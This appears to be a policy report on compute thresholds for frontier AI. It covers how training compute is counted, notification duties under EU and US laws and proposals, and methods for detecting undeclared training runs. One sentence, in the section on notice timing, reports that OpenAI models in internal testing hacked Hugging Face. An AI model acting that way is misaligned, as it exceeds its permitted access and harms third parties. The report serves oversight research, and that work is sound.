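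The Commission makes an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. The exception is reasonable for text collected from the web, but it also seems to cover data that a developer made and then published. A developer just above the threshold could get below it by publishing such data, though having to share the data with competitors is probably a stronger deterrent than anything in the guidelines.

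When a developer distils a small "student" model from a larger "teacher", the Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. It does not say directly whether to count the compute used to generate the teacher outputs that the student imitates, but the general rule and the rule on synthetic data both suggest that a developer should. The exemption can leave out most of the compute that contributed to a model. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and needed 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

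One proposal would count all the computation behind a model, including the training of any model that produced some of its data. Developers could then no longer use distillation to avoid the threshold. But a teacher model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP would put all its students above the European threshold, even one small enough to run on a phone. The Commission's narrower rule is more practical, though it misses some capable student models.

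### Discarded runs, merged models and later fine-tuning

Developers usually try many designs before the final run. The Frontier Model Forum would not count discarded versions and branches, because the final model contains nothing from them. The European Commission exempts compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data. It also exempts tests that measure a model without improving it. The rejected samples in the 100-to-10 example still count, because the developer had to generate them to find the 10 it used.

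Developers can also combine the parameters of several trained models, for example by averaging them. The Commission's rules then require the total to include the compute used to train each of the original models. Two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each are below the European threshold, but a model made by merging them would count as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it. The Forum also adds the compute together if the developer trains the combined model further. It treats models that only work side by side, such as a chatbot and a separate safety filter, as separate models.

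When the original developer continues to train a model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old. If another company does the training, it takes on a developer's obligations only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below this level, according to its *General FAQ*. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute.

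A third of the computation used to train the 405-billion-parameter model is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Another company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the model without reaching the limit, even though that is more than the threshold for a whole new model. If the company did not know the original figure and could not estimate it, the limit would be a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the same modification would bring the company under the rules.

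The rules also appear to leave a gap just below the threshold. Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and company B adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total, 1.05 × 10^25, is above the threshold, but A's model alone is below it and B has used less than a third of A's compute, so based on these numbers alone, neither has to notify the Commission. The Commission calls the one-third rule indicative, so it could still decide that B's changes were significant enough to count. California's vetoed SB 1047 instead set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25 operations, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

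### Low-precision arithmetic

Chips can store numbers in 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Fewer bits make each operation faster but less precise. The European Commission, the Frontier Model Forum and Epoch AI all count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The Forum does so because it thinks the total number of operations matters most for capability.

Under this rule, 6 × P × D gives the same total for a given model and data set at any precision. The chip-based method also gives the right total if the developer uses the chip's peak speed for the number format used in training. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so using the wrong peak speed would throw the total off by a factor of about two.

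An alternative proposal would weight operations by precision, on the view that a more precise operation contributes somewhat more to the finished model. It would count an 8-bit multiplication as 1 standard FLOP, a 4-bit one as 0.7, a 16-bit one as 1.2 and a 32-bit one as 1.3. These figures are provisional, and the final ones would be based on training runs that differ only in number format.

Even these modest weights could change which runs a law covers. A run of 9 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic would count as 1.08 × 10^25 and cross the European threshold, while a run of 1.3 × 10^25 operations in 4-bit arithmetic would count as 9.1 × 10^24 and fall below it. Weighting would track capability slightly better if the weights were right, but developers often mix formats within a run and would need a separate record for each. Someone would also have to repeat the experiments as low-precision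 training improved. Counting all operations equally seems better, because the threshold is already a rough measure of capability.

### Estimating the total before training

The European Commission expects developers to estimate total computation before the large pretraining run begins. A developer can multiply the planned number of parameters by the planned number of tokens and by 6, then add the computation it has budgeted for synthetic data and post-training. It can also base the estimate on the chips and days it has reserved, using the utilisation from smaller test runs. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know whether a model will exceed the threshold one to three weeks before final pretraining starts.

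The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The developer must record its method, assumptions and uncertainties. The Frontier Model Forum's 5% figure covers only the combined effect of leaving small operations out of the formula.

A 30% margin of error matters most near the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If a developer estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the estimate is acceptable even if the true total is 1.17 × 10^25. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, the true total could exceed the threshold while staying within the margin. The Commission does not require notification for estimates in that range, but it tells every developer whose estimate is below the threshold to monitor its actual and expected compute closely. To be sure of hearing about every run above 10^25, a government could require notification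 for estimates of 7.7 × 10^24 or more.

If a run grows past its estimate, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run has crossed or will cross the threshold. For example, a developer might plan to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model with 100 billion parameters, then decide halfway through to add 2 trillion tokens. Training on those tokens takes another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the expected total to 1.02 × 10^25. The two weeks start when the developer makes that decision, even if the run will not cross the threshold for another month. The count also includes any training the developer does after the model's release, so a model can cross the threshold then too.

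### One project on both sides of the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. Pretraining takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. In reinforcement learning, the model generates 4 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from 1 trillion of them, which adds 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. One trillion of the pretraining tokens are synthetic. The developer used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate 2 trillion tokens with a larger model, which has 500 billion active parameters, and kept the better half. Training the larger model had taken 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer also abandoned a trial run that used 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

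| What the developer counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 8.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 9.8 × 10^24 | No |
| Commission's rules, synthetic data kept private | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Commission's rules, synthetic data published | 9.8 × 10^24 | No |
| Commission's rules, private data, plus the abandoned run | 1.3 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Commission's rules, private data, plus the larger model's training | 7.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
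| Commission's rules, private data, all operations in 4 bits and weighted at 0.7 | 8.3 × 10^24 | No |

The finished model and its capabilities are the same in the first six rows. If a law sets a threshold without counting rules, a developer this close to the threshold can therefore choose a counting method that keeps the total below it. Detailed rules reduce that freedom, but, as Erben and colleagues warn, each definition also gives developers a reason to design their training around it. The Commission says its list of exemptions may change as the technology does.

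## What is notified, when, and what the government does with it

Of the laws compared here, only the EU's AI Act now requires a company to tell a government about a particular model because of the compute used to train it. The United States had a similar federal requirement from October 2023 until January 2025. American state laws and most pending federal proposals instead call for published safety documents, incident reports or government testing of finished models.

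### The American reporting rules of 2023 and 2024

The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), issued by President Biden on 30 October, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, models above the order's compute threshold. Its legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information from companies to assess whether industry can meet the needs of national defence.

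Companies had to describe any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how they secured those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Separately, owners of very large computing clusters had to report those clusters. The order gave the department no power to stop a training run.

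In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, proposed a rule that would put these reports on a regular schedule. Companies would report each quarter on that quarter's large runs and clusters and on those planned for the next six months, according to *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), a comment filed for the Future of Life Institute. BIS would then send each company questions to answer within 30 days, and could ask for clarification within another seven.

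In a comment, Chaudhry supported the rule but thought the reports would be hard to interpret without more context. A company would declare its next run without having to describe the safety measures it already had, so Chaudhry wanted the first report to cover everything up to that date. Chaudhry also asked for raw red-team data. Companies usually report averages, which can look reassuring even if a model gives useful help with a biological attack in one test out of a thousand. Chaudhry wanted anonymous profiles of the testers too, since a test by people with no expertise in biology is weak evidence about biological risk. The final request was for a confidential channel for employees who thought their company's report was misleading.

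None of this took effect, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final. The revocation ended the federal reporting duty after less than 15 months. Trump adopted what the Hoover Institution describes as a "light touch" approach that put innovation and competitiveness first.

### The European notice

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold, so the notice can be due before training ends. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially important for models that a developer plans to release openly, because the rules are harder to enforce after release.

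The notice can be short. It must show that the model meets the threshold, which for most developers means giving an estimate of training compute and an explanation of how they made it. If the developer also argues for an exemption and the Commission rejects its arguments, the extra duties apply, including risk assessment, testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity. If a developer fails to file, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

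The Act does not require the Commission to approve a training run, so training can continue while officials read the notice. They may ask for documents, test the model or require the developer to reduce a risk, and the Commission can fine a company that does not comply. The Act covers models offered on the European market, so it largely excludes models that a company trains purely for its own internal processes.

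The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but it does not have to publish the notices that companies file. Outsiders would therefore learn of a notice only from the list or from the company.

### A report that works as a licence application

MIRI's treaty draft, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, would require far more information, and earlier. Before training begins, the government of the country where the run will take place, not the developer, would report to a new international agency. The report would have to include all the training code and an estimate of the total compute. The agency's staff would also get supervised access to all the data and could refuse the run if that access were insufficient.

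If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run is approved. But the agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time, and the government's only remedy is to appeal to the agency's director or executive council. The agency also approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during training. The developer reports these changes as it makes them.

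Once training starts, the agency may monitor it and ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model). If it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour, it can pause that run or a whole class of similar runs until it considers them safe. The executive council can, by a two-thirds vote, exempt activities such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

The draft's "report" is really a licence application, because the agency can refuse a run or delay it indefinitely. A government that only wanted to know what its companies were training could use a much simpler procedure.

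### State laws that cover developers but not individual runs

California's SB 53 applies to a company as soon as it begins a large enough training run, but the company doesn't have to tell the state that the run has begun. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a transparency report. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

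The closest thing to a notice in SB 53 is a summary that large developers send the Office of Emergency Services of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They send one every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Officials could learn of an unreleased model from these summaries, but only after the company had trained it and assessed its risks.

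New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also requires large developers to register with the state. Officials learn from registration which companies the law covers, but a registered company can start any number of training runs without filing anything about them. AEI does not list notice of a run among the subjects of these two laws or the one in Illinois.

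The Carnegie report explains this design as a response to two risks: lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. Ziosi presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence in the meantime. She says California still needs to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. A notice of each large run would help with both, because officials could compare what a company planned to build with what it later disclosed.

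### Review of finished models in Washington

The federal government now focuses on the period just before release. In June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409) set up a voluntary system. Developers may ask whether a model they are working on counts as a "covered frontier model", and may give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order does not require anyone to give notice of a training run, and it states that the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

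According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), the president had been due to sign a more ambitious version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. Officials then worked out the details with companies over the summer and decided not to publish them.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of the framework's contents in August. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does. Several officials from different parts of the administration take part. The government reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, so the review comes after nearly all the training.

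The government's actions in June suggest that the system may be less voluntary than the order says. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, because companies now know what may happen if they refuse a request. OpenAI's behaviour is consistent with this, though the company might have agreed to a delay anyway.

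### Bills and proposals from 2026

The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. According to the House of Representatives' text, the bill's purpose is federal oversight of the "development and deployment" of frontier AI, but its main duties resemble California's. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) lists a published safety framework, incident reports to the Commerce Department, and independent verifiers for the largest developers. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports. None of these duties would require developers to tell the government before they begin a training run.

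The bill could also make it harder for states to require such notice. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the bill would stop states from creating new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. A court might well treat notice of training runs as a form of risk transparency, in which case the bill would block state notification laws without creating a federal one.

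Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out the company's preferred rules in June 2026, some months before its draft bill began to circulate. The rules would let the government block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The Decoder lists the main reporting duties as a safety framework, documentation for high-risk models, a risk report at least every six months, and notice of serious security incidents within 15 days, but does not list notice of a training run.

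Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in October 2026 that companies disclose the role AI plays in building their new models. Officials could not learn this from a FLOP count, and it matters because a company whose AI systems do much of its research may improve its models quickly without using more compute. The disclosure would describe how companies do research, so it could accompany a notice of a training run but not replace it.

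Anthropic's chief executive has since gone further than the company's June plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Notice of training runs is not among them, but embedded evaluators with the same access as employees would probably learn of a large run before it started.

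| Law or proposal | Notice of a training run required? | When officials hear from the developer | What officials can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the Commerce Department's proposed rule | Yes, until January 2025 | Every quarter, for plans up to six months ahead | Ask questions |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models headed for the EU market | Within two weeks of the developer knowing | Ask for documents, test the model, require changes |
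| MIRI treaty draft | Yes, through the government | Before the run, with a wait of at least 30 days unless approved sooner | Refuse, monitor or pause the run |
| California's SB 53 | No | At release, after incidents, and in summaries of internal risk | Seek penalties for violations |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, only registration of the developer | At registration, at release and after incidents | Seek penalties for violations |
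| Executive Order 14409 | No | Up to 30 days before release to partners, if the developer agrees | Test the model |
| FRONTIER Act | Not among its main duties | At release and after incidents | Suspend a model in an emergency |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Not among its main duties | Every six months and after incidents | Block or deter release |
| Amodei's November 2026 principles | Not among the five | Through risk assessments and embedded evaluators | Enforce a waiting period |

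### Whether the notice arrives in time

A large training run can take less time than one reporting cycle. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100 chips would complete 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days, so a run that started on 1 February would finish around the end of March. Under the Commerce Department's proposed rule, reports for the last quarter of the year would have been due in mid-January. If the company had already planned the run by then, officials would have heard about it roughly two weeks before it began. If the company decided on 20 January, they would have heard in mid-April, about two weeks after the run finished, and could have waited another month for answers to their questions.

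In a 2024 comment, Chaudhry made the related objection that important developments can happen within days, between two quarterly reports. Chaudhry proposed requiring companies to report any unforeseen dangerous capability within a week of discovering it. This rule helps with surprises during training, but it does not cover a run that a company decides on and completes between reports. To cover such runs, the law has to tie the deadline to the run itself, as the European and MIRI procedures do.

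Erben and colleagues estimate that developers learn one to three weeks before final pretraining that a model will exceed the threshold. On that estimate, a notice filed at the EU's two-week deadline would arrive between a week before pretraining starts and a week after. Officials would have time to prepare tests and question the company during training, but not to decide beforehand whether the run should start.

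A fixed wait before training solves that problem but can leave chips idle, which costs $2.4 million a day for 50,000 chips at the rental price assumed earlier. If a company learned one to three weeks before its planned start that the run would be covered, and filed at once, a 30-day notice period would delay the run by 9 to 23 days. If the chips sat idle for that time, the delay would cost roughly $22 million to $55 million, on top of a training bill of about $140 million. The real cost is probably well below that, because companies can use the chips for experiments or to serve customers, and would learn to file earlier. But companies could not plan for the cost if the agency could extend the period without limit, as MIRI's draft allows.

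Under Amodei's proposal, a company that has trained a much stronger model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which could grow longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The period proposed for legislation is 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters' reporting cited in Parekh's *AI* (2026). The wait would slow research, which is its purpose, but little hardware would stand idle because the company could still sell the new model and continue research with older ones.

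A regulator could enforce such a wait only if it knew when the new model had become usable, so the law would have to require companies to report at least that training had finished. Parekh also reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The public knows this because Anthropic chose to announce it. Under a notification law, officials would know the planned start date of every covered run, including runs by companies that would prefer not to disclose it.

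Review before release comes too late for anything that happens inside the company. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing, so a review starting 30 days before release would not have prevented the hack. A notice alone would not have prevented it either, but officials could have used it to ask beforehand how the company planned to contain the models.

### Paperwork without power

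Critics of requiring only notification say that it produces little besides documents. Their best example is Executive Order 14110, which let the Commerce Department learn that a company planned a dangerous training run and question the company about it, but did not let the department do anything more.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or limit the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk reports that provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, while final orders would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), a developer could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

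A company that violated an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. The maximum fine for one violation is about four times the daily cost of leaving the 50,000 chips idle, so a company would usually do better to stop training, unless it expected to lose a great deal of business from the delay. But the Secretary can suspend only a run that officials know about. Without notice, officials would depend on incident reports, published documents, verifiers or informants, and a company in the early weeks of training may have no incident to report. Adding a short notice requirement to the FRONTIER Act would make its emergency power much more useful, and would cost companies very little compared with the bill's existing duties.

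Notices also have some value even if the government cannot block a training run. Officials can use them to schedule tests, hire specialists and warn the operators of hospitals or power grids that more capable hacking tools may be months away. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime, so a company that misstates the purpose of a run in its notice risks prosecution. If it had no duty to notify, it could avoid that risk by saying nothing.

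The export controls of June 2026 are further evidence against the objection. The government had no AI licensing law when it became worried about Anthropic's models, but it was able to use export controls within weeks. Those controls were meant for transfers of technology, however, and it is much less clear that they could stop a company from training a model in its own data centre. Officials who improvise also have no fixed standard to apply, so a company cannot tell in advance what will cause them to act. A notification law that specified what happens after notification would be fairer to developers and more effective.

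### Trade secrets and secret rules

Even a short notice would be useful to competitors, because the start date and size of a run suggest when a company will release its next model and how much it is spending. The training code that MIRI's draft would require is far more sensitive, because it contains the methods that let one company get more capability than another from the same compute. A foreign government that obtained the code could save years of research.

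The draft addresses this with supervised access, logs and a ban on sharing information about declared runs unless the agency finds a violation. These measures reduce the danger but concentrate it in one agency, which would hold the training code of every leading company. That agency would be one of the most attractive espionage targets in the world, and its staff would come from countries that compete with one another. For most purposes, it would be better to keep the code at the company, let inspectors read it there when they have a reason to, and include only the date, place, purpose and estimated compute in the notice.

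Existing laws protect filings of this kind. The Defense Production Act restricts publication of confidential business information that the government collects under it, and the AI Act requires similar secrecy from the Commission. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Executive Order 14409 calls for protections against both insider leaks and hacking. None of these measures can rule out a leak, but companies already give tax authorities, patent offices and defence agencies information of comparable value.

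A government can keep companies' filings confidential and still publish its rules, but the American review system has kept the rules confidential too. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that neither the thresholds nor the list of trusted partners who get early access to the most powerful models would be public. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether companies could still share models with foreign governments.

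The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a model while allowing a competitor's. It gives no evidence that either has happened, and accepts that the action against Anthropic's Mythos model may have been legitimate, but argues that nobody outside the government could tell. Tech Policy Press suggests a sensible compromise in which officials would keep the tests classified, because publishing them would help developers and attackers prepare, but would publish a compute or capability screen so that companies know whether they will face a review.

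### Legal authority and compelled speech

The history of Executive Order 14110 is a strong argument for putting notification in a statute. The Defense Production Act gives the president fairly clear power to survey industries that matter to national defence. Critics doubted that this power extended to permanent supervision of commercial software, and recent Supreme Court decisions have made it riskier for agencies to rely on broad readings of old laws. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of vast economic or political significance. A quarterly questionnaire might have survived a challenge under this doctrine, but a power to block models under the same law probably would not have. No court settled the question, because the next president revoked the order, which took only a signature.

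The Center for American Progress makes the same complaint about the 2026 reviews, which it says Congress has not explicitly authorized. It wants legislation that would let the executive branch temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The FRONTIER Act includes several of these safeguards, and according to its sponsors' summary, it would be the only way a federal body could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

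A statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts usually allow laws that require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, but they are more sceptical of laws that require businesses to give opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making online companies write reports on how their services might harm children. The court reached that conclusion even though the state, which could demand to see the reports, did not plan to publish them.

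The case suggests that a duty to report the date, location and estimated compute of a run would probably survive a legal challenge, because these are facts about a company's industrial activity. A duty to predict what dangers the finished model might pose is much more vulnerable to one, though a legislature could reduce the risk by asking for test results instead of opinions.

The legal position changes again if officials can refuse permission to train. Some legal analysts think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, and that courts would probably accept an approval system if it had the safeguards they require of other systems of prior permission. Those safeguards normally include a prompt decision and quick access to a judge. The clause in MIRI's procedure that lets the agency extend its review without limit would therefore run into legal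 trouble in an American version.

### Large and small companies

Rules written with the help of leading companies may suit those companies best. When Amodei called in June 2026 for government power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would face new accusations of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply that their bill covers only the largest developers. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, congressman Scott Franklin says the bill applies to "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, and that tying coverage to spending on AI research leaves start-ups free to build without red tape.

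If developers only have to file a short notice, the cost is too small to give large companies much of an advantage. If the law also requires audits, secure facilities or a long wait, large companies have a real advantage because they can spread the costs over more revenue and sell other models while they wait.

Keeping the review rules secret can favour large companies even when compliance costs nothing. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the White House to publish its review framework, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The companies that attended the preview can plan their next models and release schedules around the rules. A smaller competitor has to guess whether its model will be covered, and may find out only when officials contact it. Exempting less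 advanced developers from the review spares them some work, but it does not help a developer that is about to catch up.

Publishing the rules would remove most of that advantage. Amodei's proposals raise a different problem, because rules based on what Anthropic already does would cost Anthropic less to follow than its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the safety standard to which Anthropic hopes to pull its competitors is itself "woefully inadequate", but agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Both conditions would make the law less valuable to an incumbent looking for protection, since the company could not use a weak federal rule to escape stricter state laws or liability.

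## How governments could find training runs that were not notified

If a company doesn't file a notice, officials have to discover that the training run exists before they know whom to ask or which data centre to visit. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, distinguish verifying the compute that developers declare from making sure that no run goes undeclared. The second task requires evidence about every large group of AI chips, including any that the owners have kept secret, rather than about a single run.

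### Checking a declared figure

The check that takes the fewest resources compares several estimates of a run's total compute. A developer can report one total based on the model's design and another based on chip hours, and officials can make a third estimate from the electricity used. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues treat only an implausible gap, such as more than tenfold, as evidence of a false report. This makes the check weak near a threshold. If a company declared 8 × 10^24 FLOP and officials estimated 3 × 10^25 from its electricity use, the gap would not prove that the company had lied. A company that falsified all its documents consistently would also pass.

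If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider's billing records show how many it used, how they were connected and for how long. This gives an upper limit on the size of the run, since the developer may have used some of the time for other work. The records are less useful when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, where the Commission would need help from other governments.

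Officials can also estimate training compute from a finished model's performance, because models trained with more compute generally perform better. If the developer of a very strong model declared little compute or none, officials would have reason to ask questions. But the developer may simply train efficiently. Kaplan has said that outsiders typically overestimate Anthropic's training compute, which suggests that officials using this method would suspect some honest companies.

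### Registers, customer checks and chip sales

Officials who have a register of large chip clusters know where an undeclared run could take place. Executive Order 14110 required owners to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP/s, equal to about 100,000 H100 chips. A cluster a tenth of that size, running at half its peak speed, could complete 10^26 FLOP, the order's threshold for notifying the government of a training run, in under eight months. The register would therefore have left out some sites capable of a run above that threshold.

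At the other extreme, MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would give each country 120 days to bring every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Each country would register the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any of them.

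Customer checks apply to companies that rent compute. Erben and colleagues compare them to the identity checks that banks make to prevent money laundering. A cloud provider would have to find out who controls any customer that uses more than a set amount of compute, and possibly what the customer wants it for. Executive Order 14110 called for a basic version covering foreign customers. The banking rules show that such a system can be administered, but it would miss companies that own their chips. It would also work poorly for customers that use several providers, unless one office combined the providers' reports.

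Sales records can cover owners too, because very few companies make the essential parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace all but around a million of the rest. A million chips could complete 10^26 FLOP in less than three days if they were all as fast as an H100 and in one place.

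A chip's location may also be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total, though it used public sources and looked only for large sites. A government that can demand records from chip sellers should be able to locate a much larger share.

### What 16 unmonitored chips could train

The MIRI draft would leave groups of up to 16 H100-equivalent chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside the declared facilities. At 10^15 FLOP/s each and 50% utilisation, such a site performs

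16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

It would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft's reporting duty begins, and about four years to reach 10^24, above which the draft bans training. Scher and colleagues estimate half these times because they assume 8-bit arithmetic. The table extends the calculation to higher thresholds, with an assumed power use of about one kilowatt per chip, including cooling.

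| Size of run (FLOP) | Time at a 16-chip site | Chips needed to finish in six months | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2 weeks | 2 | 2 kW |
| 10^23 | 5 months | 13 | 13 kW |
| 10^24 | 4 years | 130 | 130 kW |
| 10^25 | 40 years | 1,300 | 1.3 MW |
| 10^26 | 400 years | 13,000 | 13 MW |

A government with a threshold of 10^22 FLOP would have to rely largely on developers' honesty, because a small firm could exceed it with equipment that fits in an ordinary office. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained with about that much compute have so far appeared harmless. Their draft's ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP is the weaker point, because an unmonitored site could use that much compute to improve an already strong open-weight model in five months, or about ten weeks using 8-bit arithmetic.

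For training runs of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, a single 16-chip site is too small to matter, so officials can concentrate on clusters of roughly a thousand chips or more, which are much rarer and harder to hide.

### Satellite images and electricity use

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all the smaller ones. The cooling units on a 1,000-chip data centre resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-chip data centre fits entirely in a 12-metre container.

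By this measure, a six-month run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s is just large enough to find from above, while one of 10^25 is well below the limit. Both will be harder to find on newer chips, which need less power for the same work. Utility records have a similar limit, because hundreds of data centres draw more than 10 megawatts, as do many smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. Images and utility records can help identify places to inspect, but not what the chips inside are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out undetected facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owners hid them. Their 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

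Officials can learn much more from electricity use once they know about a site and can install their own meter. During training, chips alternate about once a second between computing at high power and exchanging results at lower power. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector that follows this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. In simulated five-minute recordings, it recognised at least 96% of undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

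They also tested eight ways of disguising a run. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of the recordings, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267%. A company has little reason to double its compute to avoid sending a short notice. However, the power data were synthetic, and other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm can set off the detector. Hardware tests are at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), for example, uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip.

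### Shavit's snapshots and spot checks

Much of this research goes back to a scheme that Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after an early language model. It would let inspectors establish what a company's chips had been doing over the past few months without seeing its data or models. It has five steps:

1. Governments follow each new chip from the factory and keep a directory of owners.
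2. At random times, built-in software on each chip saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. It also records a hash, a short code that practically no other snapshot would produce.
3. The company keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and copies of the model at regular intervals.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory, check them for tampering and read the hashes.
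5. The company shows that each hash matches a transcript. On computers that both sides trust, short parts of the training run again to test whether the transcript is genuine.

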